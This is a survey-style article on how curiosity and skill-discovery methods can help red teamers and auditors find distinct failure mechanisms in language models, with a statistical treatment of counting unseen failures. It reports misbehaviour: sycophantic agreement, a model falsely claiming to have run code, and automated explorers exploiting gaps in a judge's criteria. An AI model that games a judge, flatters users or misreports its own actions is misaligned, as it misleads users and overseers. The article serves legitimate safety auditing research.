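# Curiosity and Skill Discovery as Tools for Finding Distinct Failures in AI Models

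## The search problem and the basic terms

Curiosity and skill discovery are two groups of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Usually the reward comes from a task, such as points in a game. Curiosity methods instead reward the program for encountering things it predicts badly. Skill-discovery methods reward it for behaving in several ways that an observer can tell apart. People who test AI models for faults have begun to use both, because testing also requires exploration. A language model accepts almost any text, the texts that trigger its faults may be a tiny fraction of these, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they are.

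Red teaming is when people or programs attack a model to make it misbehave. In alignment auditing, investigators look more broadly for unwanted behaviour, often before release. Both involve a target, the AI model under test. An explorer, which can be a model or an algorithm, searches for inputs or changes to the target's internals that make the target fail. A judge (a classifier, another model or a person) decides whether a response is a failure.

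### Why a search for failures repeats itself

The obvious design rewards the explorer whenever the judge reports a failure. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tried it on a chatbot built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. As the explorer, a second copy of Gopher wrote questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether the replies were offensive. Before any training, 3.7% of half a million questions (18,444) drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but by then 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent such a loss of variety by penalizing the explorer for drifting from its original way of writing.

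The trained explorer found about ten times as many failures, but to someone who has to repair the chatbot, much of that gain looks like the same problem found repeatedly.

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) attribute the repetition to the reward. Once a few prompts work, training makes them more probable, and the reward is the same for repeating an old success as for finding a new one. In their view, an ideal explorer would find every effective prompt.

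The problem persists in models newer than those of 2022. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter explorer three times with a success-only reward and measured how much its attacks on the same request differed. This spread eventually fell to about 0.62 times the untrained explorer's, while the success rate rose. In two of the three runs, the spread first grew to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, so a short experiment could have led to the wrong conclusion. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an explorer trained alone used a single tactic in most of its attempts.

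This tendency toward repetition has exceptions. In the experiments in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the untrained explorer's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained explorers, but among the trained explorers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that an audit is limited by the scenarios the auditor can anticipate. An explorer that settles on the first failure it finds does little to widen those limits. The auditor therefore wants at least one example from each failure mechanism. A failure mechanism is a cause inside the target model that produces a set of failures, and removing it removes them all.

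### Five terms from reinforcement learning and information theory

- A state is the situation an agent is in when it acts. For an explorer that chats with a target, the state might be the conversation so far.
- A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. "After a refusal, rephrase the request seven times in ten and change the subject otherwise" is a policy.
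- A reward is the number the agent receives after acting, and training makes well-paid actions more probable. A success-only explorer gets 1 for a failure of the target and 0 for anything else.
- Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over a set of possibilities: H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), in bits. An explorer that divides its time equally among eight topics has a state entropy of 3 bits, and one that never leaves a single topic has 0.
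- Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S). If a policy receives one of four equally likely codes and the topic it chooses always gives the code away, topic and code share 2 bits; if it chooses topics the same way under every code, they share none.

Calculating entropy or mutual information requires deciding when two states count as the same. This is easy in a maze, but two prompts almost never match word for word, so a method for text has to compare them through a representation, the set of features it uses to measure similarity. A common choice is a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a sentence so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.

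### Three families of exploration objective

An exploration objective rewards an agent for novelty, coverage or distinguishability, regardless of any task. *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for learning without task rewards, divides these objectives into knowledge-based, data-based and competence-based methods. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), Keller, Kutscher and colleagues use nearly the same categories but call them curiosity, entropy and competency. They offer these categories only as a way to organise the field, since some algorithms combine elements of several. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses just two groups and places rewards for rarely visited states under curiosity.

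Curiosity methods reward an agent for surprise. The agent has a model that predicts what will follow from an action, and the reward is the size of the prediction error. If the model predicts a refusal but the agent gets a helpful answer, the reward is large. After enough similar conversations, the prediction improves and the reward shrinks, so other conversations offer higher rewards. Some versions train several predictors and reward disagreement among them, and others reward improvement in prediction instead of error.

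Objectives for even coverage reward the agent for reaching states that are rare in its past experience, regardless of how predictable they are. Even an empty room, which is easy to predict, keeps its bonus until the agent has visited it often. In a small environment, the algorithm can count visits to each state and shrink the bonus as the count grows. In a large one, hardly any state recurs exactly, so many methods instead measure the distance from a new state to its nearest neighbours among past states. A long distance indicates that the agent has explored little of that area.

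To learn distinguishable skills, the algorithm gives the policy a random code, usually written z, before the policy acts. A separate classifier then predicts the code from the resulting behaviour. The policy receives a reward when the prediction is correct, so it learns to behave in recognisably different ways under different codes, and each code comes to select a skill that nobody specified. In an explorer for language models, one code might produce flattery and another fake technical manuals, or both might produce behaviour an auditor would never have listed.

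Researchers built all three families to prepare agents for later tasks, not to find faults. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, describe the usual two stages: the agent first learns without any outside reward, then adapts one of its skills to a task that has one. *URLB* compares methods by their scores after such adaptation. Keller and colleagues compared 24 objectives by the quality of the world model each produced. A world model is an internal simulator in which an agent can plan, and they measured its quality by later performance at walking, manipulating objects and playing a survival game.

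Those scores don't involve a judge or any failures. They also favour reaching states that will often matter in unknown future tasks, whereas an audit can depend on finding a state that ordinary use reaches once in a million attempts. An objective's rank on walking robots is therefore weak evidence of its usefulness to an auditor.

### Where the exploration takes place

The explorer can vary the inputs it sends. Curiosity-driven red teaming works this way. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) also did this, using automated search over single user prompts to find more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. Failures found this way are easy to interpret because the unmodified target produced them in response to text that a user could have typed. The drawback is that the explorer has to find that text.

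It can also change the target's activations, the numbers a network computes as it turns a prompt into a response. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post, does this with vectors trained to change the activations in later layers as much as possible. This may bring out a behaviour even when nobody knows a prompt that triggers it. But it shows the behaviour only in the altered target, so somebody still has to show that a real input leads to it.

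Further training of the target is a more invasive method, because it changes the model being tested. A model trained on enough examples of almost any behaviour will show that behaviour, whether or not it was already present. Kane and colleagues therefore train the target on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small share of the trainable parameters. They hypothesise that a behaviour already present will surface with less change than a new one needs. Their test prompts had shown no sign that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claims to have run code, although the prompt search behind *WeirdChat* had found prompts that trigger such claims. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the behaviour reached 0.64 of its level under unrestricted training. For two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0.00. When all the parameters could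 change, the gap closed. Seeing a failure after training is therefore not enough to show that it was already present, and the evidence comes from comparing it with other behaviours under the same restriction.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, guard against the same confusion with a probability correction. They alter the model's weights until a rare event becomes common, then sample responses from the altered model. They multiply each response's contribution by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so that the estimate applies to the original. Both methods start from a behaviour that somebody has already named. An auditor can use them to find out whether that behaviour is present or how often it occurs, but not to discover which behaviours to look for.

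### A target with 1,000 kinds of conversation

Suppose a target can have 1,000 kinds of conversation, and ten of them contain failures. One mechanism causes the failures in six of those kinds, a second in three, and a third in one. In ordinary use, each query has a total probability of one in a million of falling into any of the ten failing kinds, and the target fails every time this happens.

Ten thousand ordinary queries then yield 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 expected failures, so the tester has roughly a 1% chance of seeing one. Yang and colleagues state that an event of probability μ takes about 1/μ ordinary runs to appear once, so a single failure from an unknown mechanism would take about a million queries here. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) rules out plain repeated sampling at scale as computationally infeasible.

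Even rare failures can occur often after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At one billion queries a day, the invented target would fail about 1,000 times daily, despite having passed its test.

The example leaves out that language models pick their words partly at random. Jones and colleagues found many queries that produce an unwanted output with a small probability. In *WeirdChat*, some behaviours appear in 1% of responses to a prompt and others appear consistently. A real explorer may therefore find a prompt that can trigger a failure, receive a harmless reply and move on.

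With the same 10,000 queries and a success-only reward, an explorer might find one of the six kinds that share a mechanism and stay there. It would end with thousands of failures but only one of the three mechanisms. An explorer that tried every kind ten times would use 99% of its queries on harmless conversations but find all three mechanisms.

### The premises behind the proposal

That comparison assumes that the target is clearly divided into kinds, that the explorer can visit each kind, and that the judge never errs. Without those assumptions, the case for exploration objectives depends on four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

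1. The objective spreads the search. Adding a reward for variety does not guarantee variety. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, such a reward sometimes gave explorers that were both more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals, but it also destabilised training, and some runs collapsed into very poor explorers.

2. Spread in the chosen representation tracks difference in behaviour. An explorer can collect a reward for variety by rewording a few strategies, as *PIPETTE* (2026) reports for the methods it examines. Moving the search inside the target does not remove the difficulty. The 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes many internal changes that point in mutually perpendicular directions, about as different as directions can be, and yet bring about very similar behaviour.

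3. Difference in behaviour tracks difference in mechanism. In the invented target, ten kinds of failing conversation could pass for ten separate faults when three repairs would fix them all. The opposite mistake is possible too, because two mechanisms can produce the same visible behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues group their finds by similarity of prompt and acknowledge that they do not yet know the causes, for instance why one model answers an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian.

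4. The judge recognises what the explorer finds. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier can miss whole modes of failure. Errors in the other direction attract the search: Chowdhury and colleagues saw automated methods exploit gaps in their judge's written criteria, especially for behaviours that were hard to elicit, and they needed several rounds of human review to close them. Novelty makes this harder, since the stranger a failure is, the less likely it is that whoever wrote the criteria had it in mind.

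## When two failures count as different, and how to count them

Someone who has collected a thousand failures of a target wants to know how many repairs they need. The number depends on when two failures count as the same, and failures can differ at four levels.

| Level | Two failures are the same if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | they share most of their words | compare word sequences |
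| Topic | they concern the same subject | compare sentence embeddings |
| Behaviour | the target does the same wrong thing | give a judge a written description |
| Mechanism | the same repair removes both | change the target and test it again |

Suppose a user asks for the lightest noble gas and says it must be hydrogen, and the target agrees, although the answer is helium. Rephrasing the question changes only the wording. If the user is wrong about a battle instead, the topic changes, but the target is still giving in to a mistaken user. If the target insulted the user, that would be a different behaviour. The usual diversity scores mainly capture differences in wording and topic, since self-BLEU compares word sequences and embedding scores mostly reflect subject matter. The number of repairs depends on how many different behaviours there are.

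### Same answer, different cause

The target might also say "hydrogen" without any encouragement, because it never learned the fact. The two errors look identical. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) distinguish false answers a model gives because it lacks the fact from those it gives despite knowing it. They found that the second kind is common across models and datasets, and the distinction helped reduce false answers.

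The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask again without the user's opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,476 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and medicine, and kept those that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user named a wrong option. It also swapped the letters and texts of the options, and dropped any question on which the model kept choosing the old letter, because the model might only have memorised that letter.

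A correct answer to the neutral question rules out ignorance, but it doesn't prove that the target was giving in to the user. *HACK* (2025) assigned personas, added typos, or advised that a guess is better than no answer to try to provoke errors on questions that models could answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls any error a "semantic illusion" if the model can otherwise answer the question correctly without further training.

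Failures that look unrelated can also have one cause. Chen and colleagues traced how a user's opinion travels through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by examining its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. In a run where the user had stated a wrong opinion, they replaced one head's output with its output from the run without the opinion, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. A few heads in the earlier layers had large effects. These "opinion heads" bring in the user's opinion several layers before the model settles on an answer.

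The researchers then repeated this with other kinds of prompt. When the user proposed a wrong answer to a trivia question that had no answer options, eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. Eight also matched when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, as in "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". But when the user asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer, only four matched. Several of the heads specific to this case encoded the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

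A sentence embedding would probably place "Are you sure?" and "I believe the answer is (B)" close together and far from the trivia question, because both object to the same correct answer. Grouping by attention heads gives nearly the opposite result.

### A definition by intervention

An auditor can test whether two failures share a mechanism by listing possible repairs and recording which ones remove each failure. Relative to that list, the failures have the same mechanism if exactly the same repairs remove both, and different mechanisms otherwise.

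A repair is useful here only if it leaves other failures, and the target's normal abilities, mostly unchanged. Chen and colleagues also found heads in later layers that retrieve whichever answer the model ends up giving, right or wrong. Disabling those heads would presumably stop right answers as well as wrong ones. Disabling a small set of opinion heads in Llama came close to being a useful repair, removing most of the false agreement with little loss of accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads, so a mechanism that has a compact repair in one model may not have one in another. For the trivia questions and the descriptions, the evidence comes from replacing single heads, which is weaker than showing that one repair fixes the failure in every format.

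The repair can also be a change to the input. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) tests whether confident errors on multi-step questions come from missing facts or poor reasoning by supplying the correct intermediate answers one at a time. The first answer alone made confident errors worse. With three supplied, the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance, and the paper concludes that missing knowledge was the cause. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because supplying intermediate answers also leaves the model less reasoning to do, so the repair acts on both suspected causes.

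Real repairs work by degrees, so someone has to decide how large an effect is enough. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, studied three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. To steer each one, they averaged the model's activations over examples with the behaviour, subtracted the average over examples without it, and added the resulting vector to the activations while the model ran. They counted a layer as selective if steering there changed the intended behaviour by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as any other. Steering false agreement in Qwen3-30B changed it by 16.6 points on average across layers, and changed the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. Steering was less selective in other cases, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which steering praise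 changed it by 38.8 points but also changed another behaviour by 7.9.

One of their examples shows why the number of failing replies is not the number of failures. A user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and agrees. The reply contains both flattery and a false statement, and fixing either one could leave the other in place.

### Overlapping causes and the choice of grain

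Mechanisms can share parts. In the model that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied most closely, the directions for false and correct agreement were almost the same in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones). By layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07. A repair in an early layer would therefore probably affect both kinds of agreement, while a repair in a later layer can treat them separately.

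This also explains why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were a single behaviour. A vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction of each behaviour in the mixture, so steering with it shifts them all. A repair that removes two failures together is therefore only weak evidence that they share a cause, while one that removes the first and leaves the second in place is much better evidence that they are distinct.

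Testing one repair at a time can miss a mechanism. If either of two causes is enough to produce a failure, removing only one does not stop the failure, so the auditor has to try repairs in pairs. If the failure needs both causes at once, either repair fixes it, so it belongs to two sets.

We must also decide how finely to divide failures. False answers that come from ignorance, for example, can be split further. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses causal interventions to separate those that draw on what the model has learned about the subject from those that do not. A model asked for a scientist's birthplace could be relying on a learned association if it wrongly names the city where the scientist worked, but not if it names an arbitrary city.

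*Epistemic Traps* (2026), by contrast, argues that hallucination and sycophancy are formally the same problem. In both cases the model fails to distinguish the real goal from something easier to observe, such as honesty from user agreement or accuracy from fluency. If that is right, a better training signal might fix both, and a developer who can retrain the target could reasonably count one mechanism. But disabling the opinion heads would not give the target the chemistry knowledge it lacks, so an engineer limited to that kind of repair has to count two.

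The number of mechanisms therefore depends on which repairs are on the list. It is best to choose the list before looking at the failures, because an auditor who chooses it afterwards can get almost any count they want.

### Grouping responses by meaning and by internal cause

Trying every repair on every failure takes many interventions. Fewer are needed if we record which internal features contributed to each response, group the responses with similar records, and intervene only to check the groups. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) developed a method of this kind for responses in general, not only those a judge would call failures.

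They begin by sampling many responses to one prompt. Each response gets a weight based on the average probability of its words, and two descriptions. One is a sentence embedding of its meaning in the context of the prompt. The other, an attribution signature, estimates how much each internal feature active on the prompt contributed to the response. The features come from transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate parts of the model while keeping only a few features active at a time, which makes them easier to interpret. For feature j and a response of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the signature is

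a[j] = (1/T) Σₜ hⱼ × ∂ℓₜ/∂hⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation of the feature and ℓₜ is the score the model gives to token t, less the average score over the whole vocabulary. A large positive value means that the feature pushed the model toward this response, at least according to a linear approximation.

The clustering then minimises

L = H(C) + β[γD₁ + (1 − γ)D₂]

H(C) is the entropy of the clustering, which is low when there are few clusters or when one dominates. D₁ is the spread of the embeddings around their cluster centres, and D₂ is the same for the attribution signatures. This is a rate-distortion objective, which balances how detailed a description is (the rate) against how much error it leaves (the distortion). Raising β produces more and tighter clusters, while raising γ gives more weight to meaning.

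The algorithm starts with a single cluster. It assigns responses to centres, recomputes the centres, splits a cluster when the drop in spread outweighs the added entropy, and dissolves a cluster when the drop in entropy outweighs the added spread. It always converges, though not necessarily on the best solution.

Cho and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-8B on 300 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions with more than one valid reading, and sampled 500 distinct responses to each. For comparison they used k-means, a standard clustering method, on the embeddings alone and on the signatures alone, with the number of clusters chosen to match the entropy. The joint method had the lowest combined spread in 94% of the settings. With β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the results were:

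| Clustering | Entropy | Spread in meaning | Spread in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.87 | 0.18 | 9.15 |
| Meaning only | 1.83 | 0.13 | 42.07 |
| Attribution only | 1.83 | 0.18 | 29.48 |

The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because the joint method minimises nearly the same quantity that the comparison scores. Attribution spread is on a much larger scale than spread in meaning, so it makes up almost all of the combined score at equal weights. Surprisingly, clustering by attribution alone does much worse on attribution than the joint method, probably because k-means normally minimises squared distances, while this spread adds up absolute ones. The row for meaning is more informative. It shows that clusters that are tight in meaning can contain responses with very different signatures, which is a problem for an auditor who sorts failures by embedding.

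Clusters can reflect the style of a false answer rather than the cause of the error. For the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", the model invented many different singers. At β = 0.5, the method found three clusters that differed in style: a solo artist with the song title in bold, a band with added detail, and an answer with little formatting. The singers varied widely within each cluster. Raising β to 0.75 gave five clusters, and raising it to 1 gave nine. These began to separate supergroups from bands described by genre, and solo singers from groups. An auditor who stopped at three clusters could describe how the model formatted its answers but could not explain why they were false.

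To check whether the signatures identified causes, the researchers took the most central response in each cluster and selected its five or ten strongest features. They suppressed or amplified these features in the prompt by varying amounts and measured how the model's scores for responses in the cluster changed. The rank correlation between intervention strength and the change in scores was between 0.20 and 0.35, depending on the settings. For clusters based on meaning alone, it was between −0.13 and 0.05. When the features came from a randomly chosen member of a joint cluster instead of the most central one, the correlation was 0.10 to 0.22, so an explanation of one hand-picked response can be a poor guide to the rest of its cluster.

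These correlations are modest, though well above the baselines, and the test does not meet the definition by intervention. It measures shifts in scores for the steered cluster, but does not show that a failure disappears or that the other clusters stay as they were. Cho and colleagues caution that a successful intervention does not prove that only those features are responsible, and that one cluster can mix several things, such as the answer, the formatting and the degree of hedging.

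The signatures are also limited by length, because they cover only the effect of the prompt. The responses had at most 20 tokens, but in a check with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the text already generated accounted for about 55% of the attribution by the thirtieth token. The signatures also record each feature's position in the prompt, so they don't line up when prompts differ in length, but an audit usually has to compare failures across prompts.

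### Estimating how many mechanisms are missing

After sorting a sample of failures by mechanism, an auditor can also estimate the chance that the next failure will have a mechanism not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once divided by the sample size. For example, if the auditor draws 200 failures independently and sorts them into 12 mechanisms, three of which appear only once, the estimate is 3/200, or 1.5%.

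Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, use an urn to explain the problem. Someone draws coloured balls, puts each one back, and asks how likely the next ball is to have a new colour. The estimate works because any ball in the sample could have been the last one drawn. If we set aside one of the 200 failures at random, the chance that its mechanism is missing from the other 199 is 3/200, because only three mechanisms appeared exactly once.

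The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but a count of three is noisy. Another sample of 200 could easily contain one such mechanism or five, giving an estimate of 0.5% or 2.5%. The percentage is also per failure, not per query. If the target fails once in a million ordinary queries, the chance that the next query reveals a new mechanism is about 1.5 in 100 million.

Anne Chao's 1984 estimator estimates the total number of mechanisms by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₁ is the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Here that gives 12 + 9/4 = 14.25. The formula follows from the fact that, for large samples, the expected counts satisfy f₁² ≤ 2f₀f₂, where f₀ is the number of mechanisms not seen, so f₀ must be at least f₁²/(2f₂). Equality holds when all mechanisms are equally common. Otherwise the true number is higher, so 14.25 is a lower bound. It is a rough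 one, because the result would have been 16.5 if only one mechanism had been seen twice.

Both estimates depend on how the auditor sorts the failures. If the auditor sorted the same 200 failures by exact wording, probably all of them would be unique, and the estimated chance of finding something new would be 100%. Mistakenly splitting one mechanism in two, with a single failure left in its own category, would raise the estimate from 1.5% to 2%.

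Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, where they used a smoothed version of Good–Turing to estimate how many theorems language models know. They asked most models for 20 theorems, repeating the same request 30,000 times, and merged names that led to the same reference page. For ChatGPT-4o, the estimate was 1,189 when they counted only names that included the word "theorem", and 2,410 when they also counted lemmas, laws, conjectures and the like.

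### Blind-spot mass

A mechanism seen once is hardly better understood than one never seen, because nobody can check a repair on a single example. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore set a threshold, τ. Blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples in the sample:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over every state x seen fewer than τ times

At τ = 1 this is the chance of seeing a new mechanism, which Good–Turing estimates as f₁/n. Higher thresholds also require the total probability of all mechanisms seen exactly k times, which is about (k + 1)fₖ₊₁/n. In the example with 200 failures, mechanisms seen once have a combined probability of about 2 × 2/200 = 2%. The chance that the next failure belongs to a mechanism with fewer than two examples is then 1.5% + 2% = 3.5%.

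Pal and colleagues applied the idea to movement data from wearable sensors and to the main diagnoses of 275 hospital admissions. In both datasets, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They take this agreement as a sign that blind spots are a general feature of deployed systems.

That figure has two problems. The paper presents the measure as a Good–Turing method but computes its results from observed frequencies, which give unseen states a probability of zero. In the example with 200 failures, that shortcut would give 1.5% instead of 3.5% at a threshold of two. The result also depends heavily on how finely the states are divided. In a public dataset of movements, the researchers divided 14 activities first into 44 states by sensor tilt and then into 78 by intensity, and the blind-spot mass rose each time although the recordings stayed the same. The sensor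 data that reached 95% used even finer states. Two datasets can therefore agree on such a number because their states are similarly fine.

A variant may be more useful in an audit because it multiplies each state's probability by how serious an error there would be, so that a rare but dangerous mechanism isn't lost among common, harmless ones.

### Species statistics in software testing

Software testers have used these methods for longer. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs in search of crashes and security holes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed treating each input as an animal caught in a survey, and the path it takes through the code, or the error it exposes, as its species. A tester who finds no vulnerability in a week can still estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. Under the statistical assumptions, that estimate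 bounds the risk that the next input exposes a vulnerability, provided that the tools would recognise one.

Software monitoring tools automatically record the execution path or the type of crash. No tool identifies the mechanism behind a language model's failure, so researchers have to sort failures using interventions or approximations such as attribution signatures.

Even with good sorting, one test can reveal many new species at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an invented program whose hundredth input enters an unexplored part of the code and covers about a thousand new elements. The Good–Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme count the inputs that contain at least one element seen only once, rather than the elements themselves. This gives 3/100, or 3%. On real programs, their method's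 median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The same correction works for a reply that flatters a user and also endorses a false claim. If two of the auditor's three rare mechanisms had appeared in the same conversation, the estimate would fall from 3/200 to 2/200, assuming the 200 are otherwise separate conversations.

### When the explorer adapts

All of this assumes that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. An explorer that learns breaks both conditions, because each success changes what it tries next.

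The Good–Turing estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose an explorer with a strong reward for novelty abandons each mechanism after one success. After 12 failures it has found 12 mechanisms, each seen once, so the estimated probability that the next failure will have a new mechanism is 12/12, or 1. The estimate would be the same even if the target had only those 12 mechanisms. An explorer rewarded only for success might return 200 failures with one mechanism, like the Gopher explorer that kept asking about being invisible. The estimated probability of finding another mechanism would then be zero, because none has appeared exactly once, however many remain to be found.

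Fuzzers have the same difficulty, since most modern ones build on inputs that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call it adaptive bias. The probability of discovering a particular error rises as the search goes on, so earlier draws predict later ones poorly. They developed two classes of estimators to deal with this bias.

Another option is to run the search for longer before relying on the estimates. Böhme ran a popular adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates became more accurate as inputs accumulated. Other researchers have suggested trusting the estimates when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan to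 test this rule, with no results yet. The study will compare a fuzzer that uses feedback with a purely random one, and will also try both on artificial programs whose reachable code is known. None of this work concerns language models, and an explorer trained by reinforcement learning may change its behavior more abruptly than a fuzzer does.

The safest approach is to separate searching from counting. The explorer can adapt freely while it looks for failures, and the auditor then takes a separate random sample for the statistics. One way is to stop training the explorer and then draw prompts from it independently. If 40% of those prompts cause failures, collecting 200 failures takes about 500 queries. The estimate describes only what this explorer would still find, which may be far less than the target contains. The auditor also has to keep repeated responses in the sample, because the Good–Turing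 estimate is calculated from how often each failure appears. Cho and colleagues removed duplicates before clustering, which is reasonable for finding groups but loses those frequencies.

Sampling from ordinary use gives an estimate that applies to ordinary use, and it also provides a direct check on the explorer. If the explorer had already found the mechanisms behind 190 of 200 randomly drawn failures, its finds cover roughly 95% of the failures that users would meet. But sampling rare failures takes many queries. At one failure per million queries, a sample of 200 failures takes about 200 million queries.

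## Rewarding surprise, and the attraction to random noise

Methods for computing a curiosity reward differ in what they treat as new. Most have problems when the target behaves partly at random, as language models usually do.

### Visit counts

The oldest method keeps a count n(s) of the visits to each state s and adds a bonus to the task reward:

bonus(s) = 1/√n(s)

The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Some versions use 1/n(s), which falls faster. Either way, a state counts as new if the agent has rarely visited that exact state.

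*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes pseudo-counts as a way to handle large environments, where states rarely recur. A density model estimates how probable each state is given the agent's past, and the algorithm derives a count from how much that estimate changes when the model learns from the state. A state the agent has never visited can then have a count above zero because it resembles states the agent has visited.

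When counting is applied to text, the result depends on how the text is represented. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics, turned the embedding of each chain of reasoning into a short code, and counted how often each code appeared. Most responses got the same few codes or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

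### Prediction error in learned features

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, reward the agent when it fails to predict the consequences of its own actions. Each step works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the current state and the next one into lists of features, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁).
2. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action aₜ the agent took in between. The encoder and the inverse model train together to improve this guess.
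3. A forward model receives φ(sₜ) and aₜ and predicts the features of the next state, φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
4. The agent receives the reward (η/2) × ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where η sets the scale.
5. The forward model learns from the transition, so a similar one pays less next time.

Something counts as new here if the forward model predicts it badly. An explorer's action would be its next message, and the forward model would predict features of the target's reply.

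An agent that had to predict every pixel would keep making errors about things like leaves moving in a breeze, and earning rewards for those errors, although the leaves have no bearing on anything it does. The inverse model is meant to prevent this. Guessing the agent's action doesn't require information about the leaves, so the encoder isn't trained to keep it. But *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) warns that the encoder may also drop important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

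In that study, agents trained only on curiosity played 48 Atari games. They scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games when they used features from the inverse model, and still did so in 70% when they used features from an untrained random network.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), which much the same team published two months later, goes further and drops the prediction of consequences altogether. It uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). The other, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to reproduce that list. The bonus is the remaining error:

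bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

An observation is new if it is unlike those the predictor has trained on. To check that the predictor's error measures newness, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on unseen images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

In principle the predictor could learn to copy the random network perfectly, and the bonus would then vanish even for observations it had never seen. The results on digits suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce a perfect copy, but *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) still lists as a serious drawback that the predictor adapts so well over time that the bonus fades. The method also needs a suitable initialisation of the random network.

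### The noisy television

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces the noisy-TV problem to two papers Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote in 1991. One used prediction error directly as a reward. The other addressed the trouble this causes in a random environment, and proposed rewarding errors that shrink over time. Pathak and colleagues credit the television example to a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber. If an agent watches a screen of white noise, every image is new and experience doesn't help the agent predict the next one.

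The *Large-Scale Study* explains the attraction to noise mathematically. It defines the reward as surprisal, −log p(next state | current state, action). Even if the agent's model is perfect, a transition's average surprisal equals its entropy, so the agent will seek out the most random transitions.

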